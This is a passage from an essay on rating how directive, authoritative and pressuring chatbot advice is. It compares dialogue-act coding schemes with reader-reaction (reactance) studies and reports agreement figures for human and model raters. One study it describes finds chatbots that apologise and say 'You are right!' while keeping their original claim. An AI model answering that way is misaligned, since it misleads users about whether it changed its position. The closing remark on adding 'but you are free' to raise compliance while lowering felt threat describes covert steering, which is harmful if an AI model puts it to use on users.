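Like a modal verb, a whole sentence can serve different purposes in different settings. Suppose two people are furnishing a house together by typed messages, and neither can see what furniture the other has. One writes, "i have a blue sofa for 300". If nobody has mentioned sofas yet, this only tells the partner what is available. If the partner has just described a sofa for 350, the same words are a proposal to buy the blue one instead. Di Eugenio, Moore and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues* (1998), took the first case from a real conversation and invented the second to show that a sentence's form is a poor guide to whether it is a suggestion.

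No classifier could separate the two uses from the sentence alone, because the sentence is identical in both. On the act view, a text is directive because of what its author is doing with it in a particular setting. The people being addressed routinely work this out, mostly without trouble. A rater with the whole conversation and clear instructions about what to look for should be able to do the same.

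### How coders label requests

When a stranger asks "Do you know what time it is?", the question is grammatically about the listener's knowledge, but just answering "Yes" would miss the point. The stranger is making an indirect request, which is a request made through another act, such as asking a question. The listener can work out the request because the stranger has little reason to care whether she knows the time unless he wants her to tell him.

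Researchers who study conversation label such utterances with dialogue acts, which are categories for what a speaker is doing, such as asking, promising or suggesting. The main international standard for this is ISO 24617-2. In *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2*, Bunt (2017) advises coders to "think functionally, not formally". His examples include "Why don't you go ahead", which looks like a question but is usually a suggestion. He tells coders to put themselves in the position of the person addressed and use everything that person would know. If accuracy matters most, they may also look at how the conversation continued, which the listener couldn't do at the time.

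The older DAMSL scheme already separated directing someone from mentioning a possibility. In *Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme* (1997), Core and Allen divide utterances that bear on the listener's future actions into three kinds. An info-request asks for information. An action-directive asks for some other action, as in "close the door". An open-option raises a possible action without showing a preference for it, and their example is "how about going to Joey's Pizza". On the scale of request directness, "how about" counts as more direct than "could you", but DAMSL classes a "could you" used to make a request as a directive and this "how about" as an open-option.

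The distinction suits chatbot advice well. "You need to leave him this week" is an action-directive. "You could think about whether leaving is right for you" is an open-option, provided that the rest of the reply doesn't favour one choice. If the same sentence follows three paragraphs on why the relationship is dangerous, a coder would have good reason to call it an action-directive.

ISO 24617-2 has finer labels, which Bunt defines by what the speaker wants and assumes:

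| Label | What the speaker is trying to do | What the speaker assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Get the listener to consider an action | The listener can do it, and it is in the listener's interest |
| Request | Get the listener to commit to an action, if the listener consents | The listener can do it |
| Instruct | Get the listener to commit to an action | The listener can do it and is willing to |

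The difference between a request and an instruction is therefore whether the speaker leaves room for a refusal. That is closer to what people mean by "bossy" than any list of verbs. The wording still matters a little, because Bunt doesn't treat indirect requests as mere variants of direct ones. He reads "Can you tell me what time it is?" as "Please tell me, if you can", and lets coders mark it as a conditional request. Similarly, "Could you stay with your sister for a few days?" makes it easy for the user to say she can't.

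These labels fit advice less well than requests, and they identify advice better than they measure its strength. Both relationship replies might count as suggestions, since both concern the user's own interest and neither asks her to commit to anything for the chatbot's sake. A coder could object that "You need to leave him this week" is meant to do more than get her to consider leaving, but "request" and "instruct" don't describe it well either.

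A chatbot may also have no intentions for a coder to identify. Bunt evidently doesn't see this as an obstacle, since his guidelines cover artificial participants as well as human ones. A coder can ask what a person who wrote the reply at that point in the conversation would be trying to achieve. The coder is then judging how the reply functions, which doesn't require a theory of what goes on inside the model.

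### How closely trained coders agree

Core and Allen tested DAMSL on eight conversations in which two people planned how to ship goods by rail. Three undergraduates and a graduate student labelled the 604 utterances, with two or three people labelling each conversation. They had practised on other conversations and compared their labels with reference answers. Kappa was 0.70 for whether an utterance influenced the listener's future actions, but only 0.15 for whether it committed the speaker to doing something.

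Percent agreement was 0.88 in both cases. The kappas differ so much partly because commitments were rare, which raised chance agreement to 0.87, compared with 0.60 for influence on the listener. The coders also had trouble with the word "okay". When one person says "so we'll take the train through Corning" and the other says "okay", the reply may accept the plan or just mean "I heard you, go on". Core and Allen say that in many such cases a coder would have to read the speaker's mind.

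This is fairly encouraging for rating directiveness, because the coders could usually tell when one person was trying to direct another. They had much more trouble telling whether the second person had agreed.

Finer labels bring lower agreement, at least by the ordinary measure. Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues (2017), in *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard*, report a test of the scheme from which the standard developed, which had 88 labels. For utterances that advanced the task at hand, coders chose exactly the same label 52% of the time, and kappa was 0.47. Bunt and colleagues argue that ordinary kappa is too harsh here because some labels are special cases of others. If one coder writes "answer" and another writes "confirm", they only half disagree, since confirming is a way of answering. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

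κw = 1 − (Σ wij · oij) / (Σ wij · eij)

Here oij is the share of utterances to which one coder gave label i and the other gave label j, eij is the share expected by chance, and wij is the penalty for that mismatch, from 0 for identical labels to 1 for unrelated ones. With partial credit for related labels, observed agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.76 and chance agreement from 0.09 to 0.17. Weighted kappa is then (0.76 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.71.

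A researcher surveying what people do in conversation can reasonably treat an instruction as a special kind of request and give partial credit, but this isn't fair in a study of directiveness, which aims to measure the difference between asking and ordering. The 0.71 also covers questions and answers, so it may overstate or understate how well coders handle directives.

Shipping goods and buying furniture are orderly activities with a shared goal, but everyday talk is more varied. *dassBNC2014*, a corpus Guying Zhou helped create, is a sample of everyday conversations from the Spoken British National Corpus 2014 in which coders marked the directives by hand. Their scheme combines ISO 24617-2 with speech act theory, at a level of detail between the two. The compilers found that directives varied in where they came in the interaction, when the action was due, what kind of action it was, and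 how strongly they obliged the listener.

The compilers also separate directives about tasks, such as "Take your passport with you", from directives that manage the conversation, such as "Tell me what happened next". Chatbots often write sentences like "Tell me more about how he reacts", which are imperatives but hardly boss the user about. Raters who score a whole reply need to know whether to count these sentences, and two careful raters could easily differ if the rubric doesn't cover them.

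### The right to know and the right to decide

So far the coders have labelled what a speaker wants the listener to do, but implied authority concerns the speaker's standing to ask for it. Conversation analysts, who study how people manage talk turn by turn, distinguish two kinds of standing. John Heritage describes epistemic authority, the right to know something and be believed about it. Melisa Stevanovic and Anssi Peräkylä describe deontic authority, the right to decide what people will do.

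Often, a doctor has more epistemic authority about what a drug does, while the patient has the deontic authority to take or refuse it. "This drug will lower your blood pressure" relies only on the doctor's epistemic authority. "You're starting this drug tomorrow" also claims a right to decide, and a patient could resent it even if she agreed with every medical fact behind it.

Heritage also distinguishes epistemic status, which is whether someone is entitled to know a thing, from epistemic stance, which is how certain they sound about it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) adopts this distinction to study chatbots. Problems arise when a speaker sounds certain about something that the listener regards as hers to know. For example, a chatbot that tells a user "You don't love him any more" takes a confident stance on her feelings, where she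 has nearly all the epistemic status.

For rating purposes, "Any therapist would tell you the same" is a claim to epistemic authority, and "You're not going back there" is a claim to deontic authority. A single scale for implied authority would combine them. Two raters who both read the reply correctly could then disagree, because one may be scoring how expert it sounds and the other how much it takes the decision away from the user.

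Counsellors have long had to think about who decides, because clients can ignore advice and sometimes resent it. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that tries to draw out a client's own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. Its coders separate advice given with permission from advice given without it, and they count unrequested advice against the counsellor. "You could try a week without alcohol" can therefore get different codes depending on whether the client asked for ideas. Most chatbot advice would pass this test because users ask for it. But someone who asks "Should I leave him?" has asked for an opinion, and hasn't necessarily given the chatbot permission to set her a deadline.

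Verbal response modes, William Stiles's scheme for coding therapy and other kinds of talk, separates an utterance's wording from the act it performs. Coders label each utterance twice, once for its grammatical form and once for its intent. "Could you roll up your sleeve?" is a question in form, but its intent is "advisement", Stiles's term for attempts to guide what the other person does. Double coding chatbot replies would show how often form and intent differ, and whether raters who disagree about directiveness disagree about form or about intent.

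### Overt displays of power

The label closest to directiveness as a matter of strength is "overt display of power", which Prabhakaran, Rambow and Diab (2012) introduced in *Predicting Overt Display of Power in Written Dialogs*, one of a series of studies of workplace email. Prabhakaran and Rambow (2017), in *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power*, define it as an utterance that people would interpret as limiting the possible responses more than its dialogue act does. Any request limits the response to some extent, since the reader has to agree or decline, but an overt display of power also makes it difficult to decline.

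In their example, "I need the report by end of Friday" counts, but "Could you please try to send the report by end of Friday" doesn't. Both ask for the same report by the same deadline. The stronger one contains no order and doesn't state what the reader must do, so someone could even read it as a remark about the writer's schedule. The weaker one makes a late report forgivable, because "try" allows for failure and "could you" allows for a refusal.

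The researchers told their coder not to treat polite language as giving the reader an option, so "Please come to my office immediately" counts. "Please do this if you have the time" doesn't count, because the reader decides whether she has time. But a request to be kept informed if anyone changes teams does count, because the reader has no say over whether the condition comes true. A program would need some understanding of the situation to tell these two requests apart, because both contain "if".

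The coder, an undergraduate, read 122 email threads from Enron, the American energy company whose emails became public during a federal investigation. She marked 86 of the 1,734 utterances, or about 5%, as overt displays of power. These included about 80% of the requests for action. The rest left the reader too much freedom to count as displays of power. She marked "Would you work on that?" but not the imperative "Keep up the good work!"

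Another undergraduate then labelled 595 of the utterances independently, and the two agreed on 96.5% of them. But most sentences in an email are obviously not displays of power, so chance agreement was 89.3% and kappa was 0.67. If both coders used the label equally often, those figures imply that they agreed on about 23 displays of power and disagreed on about 21 other utterances. That is respectable for a subtle judgement, but anyone who relied on a single coder would get a noticeably different set of examples if they chose another coder.

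The same imbalance makes automatic labelling look more successful than it was. Prabhakaran and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled emails. It classified about 96% of sentences correctly, but a program that never found a display of power would have got about 95% right. Its F1 was 54 out of 100, compared with about 10 for random guessing. The classifier used word patterns and dialogue-act labels. Today's language models would probably do much better, but their accuracy would be misleading for the same reason.

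Prabhakaran and Rambow then ran the classifier on a much larger set of Enron emails and compared people of different rank. Managers averaged 0.114 displays of power per thread and their subordinates 0.091. Male managers had the highest average, at 0.135, and female managers the lowest of any group, at 0.072. The exact numbers are uncertain because the classifier is so imperfect, but they suggest that displaying power is different from having it, as the researchers' definition allows. A chatbot's replies can display power even though the chatbot has no rank.

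This label combines qualities that a rubric might keep apart. "I need the answer ASAP" is directive and urgent, and suggests that the writer is entitled to the answer. A coder who marks it as a display of power hasn't recorded which of these qualities mattered. The label shows that trained people can recognise a forceful request, but not that they can score directiveness, implied authority and pressure separately.

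### Who holds authority after a challenge

Alnasser and colleagues provide the closest test so far of a model judge on something like implied authority. They studied how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer. They wrote 210 questions in seven domains, including health, law and religion, split equally between requests for facts, explanations and advice. After a model answered, a simulated user challenged it in one of six ways, such as disputing the claim ("That's completely false") or the model's right to advise ("You are not qualified to give that advice"). Each challenge came in mild, medium and strong versions, though not every type suited every question. Fourteen models responded to all 2,310 resulting scenarios, giving 32,340 replies.

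A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, read each four-turn conversation and labelled the last reply in four ways:

| Layer | Labels |
|---|---|
| Claim outcome | Maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced |
| Authority positioning | Kept by the model, transferred to an outside expert or source, or yielded to the user |
| Social strategy | Validates the user, neutral or resists |
| Evidential support | Bare assertion, reasoning, appeal to a general authority, or a named source |

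The judge also recorded whether the reply apologised.

The models usually sounded deferential but kept their original claim. They validated the user in 85% of replies and maintained their claim in 65%. About a third of replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. In one reply, a model told the user "You are right!", repeated that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and apologised for the error. A word count would detect the apology and might well score such a reply as deferential, but a coder who compared it with the earlier answer would see that the claim had not changed.

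The models kept authority in 75% of replies. They transferred it in only 6% of replies about facts and 3% of explanations, but in 28% of replies that gave advice. The figure was 57% for health advice and 49% for legal advice, but about 14% for politics and 15% for religion. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the models' referrals depend more on whether there is an obvious professional to name than on how high the stakes are.

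Transferring authority doesn't make a reply less directive. When a user warned that advice about frequent migraines could cause harm, one model replied that such migraines were "a clear medical red flag that requires professional evaluation". The judge reasonably labelled this as transferring authority, but the reply also tells the user quite firmly to see a doctor. The labels record who holds authority, not how much of it the reply claims or how strongly it directs the user.

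To check the judge, an expert annotator labelled 320 of the replies with the same codebook. Another expert labelled 100 of those without seeing the earlier labels. Alnasser and colleagues also compared another judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with the 320 human labels.

| | Llama judge and human, kappa (320 replies) | GPT judge and human, kappa (320 replies) | Two humans, kappa (100 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
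| Claim outcome | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Authority positioning | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Social strategy | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Evidential support | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Apology | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

On authority, agreement was higher between the judge and a person (0.78) than between two people (0.56). This comparison can't show that the judge is more reliable than a human expert.

The two kappas come from different samples. The 100 replies might have been harder to rate than the rest of the 320, and chance can shift a kappa considerably in a sample of 100. By a standard approximation, the human–human kappa could plausibly lie between about 0.38 and 0.74, and the judge–human kappa between about 0.70 and 0.86. A different mix of labels doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the published figures imply chance agreement of about 0.6 in both samples.

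Which human the judge is compared with matters more. Expert A labelled all 320 replies, and expert B labelled 100 of them. The 0.78 measures the judge's agreement with A, and the 0.56 measures B's agreement with A. The published figures don't include a kappa for the judge and B. If B read the codebook in an unusual way, B's agreement with A would be low even if A and the judge were reliable. If A had unusual habits that the judge shared, the judge would agree well with A but poorly with most other people. The GPT judge also agreed with A more closely than B did, which is consistent with either explanation.

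Excluding the four-way claim outcome, the Llama judge gave the same label as A and B on 84% to 96% of the replies where they agreed, depending on the layer. A and B agreed about authority on 82 of the 100 replies, so the judge matched them on roughly 69 to 79 of those. On the other 18, it could match at most one of the two. Its average agreement with A and B on the 100 replies was therefore between 69% and 88%. It may have agreed with the experts more often than they agreed with each other, or less often. Alnasser and colleagues conclude only that the judge agrees with people about as closely as the two people agree with each other. To conclude more than that, they would need more annotators on the same replies, so that they could compare the judge and each person with the consensus of the others.

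The judge also has a weakness that kappa doesn't show. Its macro-F1 for authority, which weights the three labels equally, was only 0.64. Since the judge agreed with A on 91% of replies, it must have done much worse on at least one of the less common labels. The results by task imply that models yielded authority to the user in only about a tenth of replies, so this may be the label it did badly on. Anyone studying how often chatbots yield to users would need to check the judge's accuracy on this label before relying on it.

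Models did much worse when the signs of power were less explicit. In *The Shape of Power*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had native speakers label scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films, and gave six models the same task. The annotators had written guidelines, a training session, and summaries of the story so far. In the French scenes, human agreement on how much power one character had over another was 0.57, while the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.12 to 0.35. But the best model scored 0.80 on how well the characters knew each other, compared with 0.76 for people.

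A reply that tells the user to consult a lawyer explicitly defers to the lawyer's authority. In a film scene, a viewer may have to infer from a pause or a change of subject that one character is afraid of the other. Chatbot advice probably falls between these cases, since it has no pauses but often implies authority without claiming it. The judge's good result on authority may therefore be due in large part to how openly models refer people to professionals.

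### Do codebooks only narrow the concept?

Critics of the act view can accept all these figures and still object that the codebook produces the agreement. If people disagree about what is directive, researchers can always write a rule that settles the hard cases, and coders will then agree on how to apply the rule rather than on what is directive.

In the furniture study, Di Eugenio and colleagues first gave three coders a general manual closely related to DAMSL. The coders disagreed strongly about which utterances were meant to influence the listener, partly because they couldn't consistently identify the action an utterance was about. So the researchers defined an action as putting a piece of furniture in a room or taking it out. They also told coders to label an utterance a directive if it gave the item's type, price and colour, and the room, and an open-option otherwise. With these rules,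 two coders labelled 482 utterances and reached a kappa of 0.72 for influence on the listener.

Read literally, that rule would count "We really have to get you a decent sofa" only as an option, because it names no particular sofa. The rule makes "directive" mean something like "specific enough to act on", which is useful for studying furniture purchases but isn't what most people mean by the word.

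Researchers can also narrow a concept in less obvious ways. Atif and colleagues revised or dropped features that coders kept disagreeing on in pilot studies, so the team chose the remaining features partly because they were easy to agree on. When Alnasser and colleagues merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", human agreement on claim outcome rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but the labels no longer showed whether a model had softened its claim. Bunt sensibly tells coders to use a more general label when they lack evidence for a specific one, but this could turn a disagreement between "request" and "instruct" into agreement on a vaguer label.

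But narrowing is sometimes justified, because raters can't agree on how pushy a reply is until they know which quality to score. The email study's rule about conditions seems a good example. Coders using it judge whether the reader can get out of the request, which is a large part of what makes a request forceful. The furniture rule depends on how much detail an utterance contains, which matters much less to its force.

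A better defence of a codebook is to show that its labels predict something outside it. Di Eugenio and colleagues did this for proposals. They defined a well-formed proposal as a directive that also offered to commit the speaker, made when the partners had enough information to decide. In a conversation between cooperative people, a real proposal should get a response. Of the 40 proposals that met this definition, 25 led directly to a commitment. The partners indirectly committed to nine of the others and answered four with a counterproposal. Only two got no response, both in a conversation where the partners weren't cooperating much. So even this narrow label picked out utterances that the partners themselves treated as proposals.

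Chatbot advice rarely allows such a check. The user may close the window and leave her partner a month later, or never leave, whether she took the reply as an order or as something to consider. Someone would have to ask her how she took it, and her answer might not match the trained coder's label.

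## The view that only the reader can say how directive a text is

On the act view, asking the user how she took the advice is a way to check the coder's label. On the reader view, her answer is the measurement, and the label is a prediction of it.

This view is strongest when applied to pressure. Suppose a chatbot tells two users, "Every week of waiting will cost you." One depends on her partner for the rent and lies awake feeling cornered by the message. The other has already signed a lease elsewhere and barely notices it. The wording is the same, and a coder could reasonably label both replies as the same act. A rater who knew both women well might predict their reactions, but neither that rater nor a linguist would have grounds for overruling what each woman says she felt.

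### Reactance and felt threats to freedom

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance describes one way advice can come to feel like pressure. *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat*, a chapter in a psychology handbook, sets out the theory's two main assumptions: people believe they are free to do certain things, and when something threatens or removes one of those freedoms, they often feel a drive, called reactance, to restore it. A teenager whose parents ban a film may watch it the same night, or decide that her parents know nothing about films.

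In this theory, a freedom counts only if the person knows she has it and can use it, so the same words can threaten one reader's freedom and not another's. "Don't go back to him" doesn't threaten the freedom of a user who never considered going back. The theory would also explain why "Get some rest" sounds kinder than "Move out", since few tired people care much about their freedom to stay up.

James Dillard and Lijiang Shen turned the theory into a questionnaire in 2005. In their model, a person first feels that a message threatens her freedom, and this feeling then produces reactance, which they measure as a mixture of anger and critical thoughts. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, found that this order fitted data from 955 people better than the alternatives.

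Four items measure the felt threat by asking readers how far they agree that the message "threatened my freedom to choose", "tried to make a decision for me", "tried to manipulate me" and "tried to pressure me". Only the first is about the reader's freedom. The other three are about what the message was trying to do, which a trained coder also judges, so even the standard measure for the reader view relies partly on the act view. The items also cover different qualities, so their average doesn't show which one the reader objected to. For example, trying to make someone's decision for her involves a claim to deontic authority, while trying to pressure her may not.

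### Changing the words and asking the reader

Experimenters usually test the theory by giving people forceful and mild versions of the same advice. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, on organ donation campaigns, contrasts phrases like "you must" and "you have to" with "you may", "you could" and "consider". Some forceful versions, such as an earlier organ donation message that began "Stop the denial!", are cruder than what a chatbot is likely to write.

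Forceful wording provokes people, but only a little. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between forceful language and reactance. Wording accounted for about 4% of the variation in how people reacted, and the other 96% includes measurement error as well as differences between readers. Describing the losses from ignoring advice, rather than the gains from following it, made almost no difference (a correlation of −0.02). Readers in these studies didn't react to talk of losses as a threat to their freedom, though a codebook for pressure might well list such talk as a marker.

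*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants. The results varied considerably between studies, and participants' age and gender explained some of the variation. The team also sorted the forceful features into types, which Petrova (2026) reports in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* as including imperatives, absolute claims, exclamation marks and outright statements that the reader has no choice. Messages with more of these features didn't provoke stronger reactions. That counts against any scale that simply adds up markers, although comparing studies with different topics and audiences tests this only weakly.

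### How three styles of chatbot feedback felt

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) measured how threatened people felt by a chatbot's advice. Their participants, 158 adults in the United States, each imagined themselves in two scenarios, one about their own lives (diet, sleep or money) and one about society (travel, water use or voting). In the diet scenario, a person with high blood pressure has resolved to eat better but wants a large fast-food meal tonight. The participant told a chatbot about this plan, and OpenAI's GPT-4o replied with one or two sentences meant to change the plan.

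Each participant received replies in one of three styles, the same in both scenarios. The direct style stated what to do and what not to do, as in "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite style left room for refusal, as in "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal". The third style, verbal leakage, imitated a slip of the tongue by opening with a disapproving remark and then moving to something milder. One reply began, "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle", and then suggested a salad.

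| | Polite | Direct | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.00 | 2.75 | 2.83 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | 1.73 | 2.45 | 2.39 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 2.62 | 3.00 |
| Said they would change their plan | 33% | 11% | 22% |
| Said the reply had no effect on their plan | 27% | 52% | 40% |

The polite style felt much less threatening than verbal leakage (d = 0.90) or the direct style (d = 0.77). The direct and leakage styles didn't differ significantly.

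Verbal leakage supports the reader view. The replies used many words like "might" and "maybe", so a count of hedges would put them close to the polite ones, but participants felt about as much threat from them as from "You should not". Participants also disagreed about the replies. One compared the chatbot to "a sarcastic friend", while another felt "offended and kinda upset like I was being shamed". Even the polite style made one person feel "in charge of my final decision" and reminded another of a parent.

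But the results support the wording view at least as well. The styles differed in how the model phrased its advice, and average felt threat differed between them by most of a standard deviation. Someone who knew only the style of each reply could have predicted which group would feel more threatened. If the scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the leakage group would report more threat than one from the polite group about 74% of the time. A coder who follows the act view might predict better, since the slip in a leakage reply is a recognisable criticism.

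Style accounted for about 13% of the variation in felt threat. The other 87% may reflect differences in force between replies in the same style, as well as differences between readers. The study can't separate the two because the model wrote a new reply in every conversation, so each of the 316 replies had only one reader. Cox and colleagues also told the model that direct replies needn't include reasons, while replies in the other styles often did, so participants may have resented the lack of an explanation as well as the bluntness.

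All three averages for felt threat were also well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly disagreed that the replies threatened their freedom. They were playing a part and had little to lose, since no real diagnosis or pizza was involved. Real users might react more strongly, or differ more from each other.

### Whether readers differ in level or in ranking

To separate texts from readers, several people have to read the same text, and each of them has to read several texts. A researcher can then split the threat that reader *j* reports from text *i* into parts:

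Yij = m + ti + rj + cij + eij

Here m is the overall average, ti is how far the text raises or lowers the score for everyone, and rj is the reader's general tendency to feel threatened. The term cij is any special reaction this reader has to this text, and eij is noise, such as a careless click.

Which view is right depends largely on the size of the special reactions, cij. If they are small, readers may disagree about how much pressure a text exerts but will agree on which of two texts exerts more, so an outside rater can rank texts for everybody. If they are large, even the ranking depends on who is reading, and no panel of outsiders can produce a ranking that suits all users.

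Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, came close to this design. They showed six posters urging people to use greener transport to 240 Swiss residents who had all placed themselves clearly on the political left or right. Each pair of posters had the same words but different pictures. On a five-point scale, photographing a person from below raised felt threat by 0.25 points, and showing an angry face instead of a happy one raised it by 0.55. Contrasting smoky cars with a train in green countryside raised it by 0.77 over a single image.

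Right-leaning participants felt about 0.74 points more threat than left-leaning ones from the same posters, a difference nearly as large as the biggest effect of any picture. But they weren't more sensitive to the threatening pictures, so politics changed the general level of felt threat without changing how the posters ranked. This partly supports the view, since an outsider could tell which poster would feel pushier but not how pushy it would feel to a given person. The words never varied within a pair, though, so a similar study of "must" and "could" might have a different result.

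The evidence that status matters is weaker than the example of the general and the private suggests. Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, randomly assigned 4,013 people in the United Kingdom to watch one of five animated videos. Three told the same story about eating less sugar, one narrated by a child, one by her mother and one by a family doctor. On a five-point scale of how threatened they felt, viewers averaged 2.28 for the child, 2.34 for the mother and 2.20 for the doctor. They rated the doctor as more qualified than the child, so they noticed the difference in status, but it hardly changed how threatened they felt.

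The topic mattered more than the narrator's status. A video about sunscreen averaged 1.83, and one about earthquakes, which gave no advice, averaged 1.46. The sugar video told a story about a family rather than listing orders, which may be why the narrator's status had so little effect. A doctor who says "You must stop eating sugar" might still sound more commanding than a child who says it.

A reader's own needs can matter too. In *Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication*, an experiment on online health messages, changing the language had no significant effect on how far people felt that a message supported their autonomy. People with a high need for autonomy reported more support whichever message they read, and so did people with a high need for external control. The standardised coefficient was 0.32 for both needs, which is odd given how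 different they are. One possible explanation is that some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire. In the equation, that would be a difference in rj unrelated to the messages.

The most relevant finding on culture concerns onlookers. *Observing the restriction of another person* (Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas, 2015) describes a pilot study of 197 people in Salzburg, some with an Austrian or German background and some Arabic immigrants. Participants imagined that a company refused, for no apparent reason, to interview either them or a friend, then rated how restricted and pressured they felt from 1 to 5.

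| | Austrian or German background | Arabic background |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses the participant | 4.31 | 4.32 |
| Company refuses a friend | 4.01 | 4.65 |

The two groups reacted identically on their own behalf but differently on behalf of a friend. The groups were small, and they were reacting to a refused interview rather than to advice. Still, people who rate chatbot replies are nearly always reading advice meant for somebody else. If the same pattern holds for advice, raters from different cultures could disagree where the users themselves would not.

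### Disagreement as information

When raters disagree, researchers usually average their scores or take a majority vote. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty objected in 2015 that this assumes every text has one correct label. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski later asked many people whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings or supplied more context. In 2022, Barbara Plank called such differences "human label variation" and argued that researchers should keep them in their data.

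An average rating of directiveness can hide how many readers feel pressured. Suppose ten users rate the pressure in two replies from 1 to 5. All ten give the first reply a 3. Five give the second a 1, and the other five give it a 5. Both replies average 3, but the second made half its readers feel strongly pressured. A developer who wants to avoid pressuring people needs to see the distribution, or at least the share of readers at the top of the scale.

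The average score also depends on who is on the panel. Given the 0.74-point gap between left and right in the poster study, a panel with 80% of its members on the left would rate the same posters 0.44 points lower on average than one with 80% on the right, a larger difference than the effect of the low camera angle. Someone comparing last year's chatbot with this year's could find a change in pressure that came entirely from recruiting different raters, so a report of the scores should describe who gave them.

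However, disagreement is informative about readers only if their views are steady, because a rater who clicks at random also disagrees with other people. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) propose checking this in *Consistency is Key* by asking the same people again. If raters repeat their own answers but differ from each other, they probably have different perspectives. If they can't repeat their own answers either, the text is probably ambiguous or the task too hard. In the equation, repeated ratings separate a special reaction (cij) from noise (eij).

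The researchers had 16 crowd workers label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four tasks, including judging whether a post was offensive, and were chosen because earlier raters had disagreed on them. Workers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time, so they contradicted themselves about three-quarters as often as they contradicted other people. On the offensiveness task, where one might expect firm personal views, the figures were 68.3% and 74.4%.

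The study was small, and its items were unusually contentious, but its results are a serious problem for anyone who reads every disagreement as a difference in perspective. Two specialists also tried to classify each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks. Their explanations didn't predict which items had drawn unstable answers. To report a distribution of readers' views, a study of directiveness would have to collect at least some ratings twice, because nobody seems able to tell by looking at an item whether disagreement about it reflects different perspectives or unstable answers.

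### Lay raters, trained raters and model judges

If readers are the authority on how a text affects them, ordinary people might seem better raters than experts. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary people, experts and model judges as raters of emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

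The rubric covered nine behaviours in three groups. "Soothe" means comforting and reassuring the user, and "Reframe" means offering another way to see the situation. "Endorse" means agreeing with the user about who is to blame or what other people intend, and heightening the emotion. None of these is directiveness, but Endorse overlaps with implied authority. One of the rubric's examples, "They clearly don't respect you", presents a stranger's private attitude as something the chatbot can know.

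Two annotators from a university counselling programme rated 60 of the replies. Ninety-four lay raters, all adults in the United States, rated the same 60 replies and 30 others, with about three people rating each reply. The model judges were Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement between individual lay raters is given as an intraclass correlation (ICC), and the other figures are weighted kappas.

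| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater and another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen and expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and expert average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen and Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On every group of behaviours, the models' ratings were closer to the experts' ratings than the lay raters' were. On Endorse, the models' ratings were also closer to the experts' average than the experts' ratings were to each other. Chi and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from this that the models did better than people, because the average of two experts is easier to match than either expert alone.

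Endorsement was hard for human raters to identify, but apparently not for the models. In the 30 cases where both experts marked one of the Endorse behaviours as present, a majority of lay raters agreed in 18 (60%). When both experts marked a behaviour as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time, so lay raters erred mainly by overlooking endorsement.

The small panels may explain some of this. With a single-rater ICC of 0.08, the average of three lay ratings has a reliability of only about 0.2, which is too low for close agreement with anyone else's scores. A panel of thirty might have agreed much more closely with the experts. But lay raters' general impressions were no better at detecting endorsement. They rated the friend's replies and the therapist's about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, even though the friend's replies in the full collection presented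 the user's assumptions about other people as fact more often, by 13 percentage points.

A defender of the reader view can point out that this study never asked the actual readers, the people who had written the posts, how directive they found the replies. The lay raters and the experts were all judging replies to other people's troubles. The results show that untrained onlookers often fail to label a behaviour as experts do, but not whether the person who was upset would have felt steered by it.

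### Pressure that the reader doesn't notice

The main objection to the reader view is that readers may not notice when a text is steering them. Influence often works best when people don't feel it. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the polite style had the lowest score for felt threat and persuaded the most people to change their plans. *The effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* pooled 52 studies of adding words such as "but you are free" to a request. The addition makes people more likely to comply, with a medium-sized effect (g = 0.44). A company could use such words to increase its influence over users while lowering its score on the threat scale.

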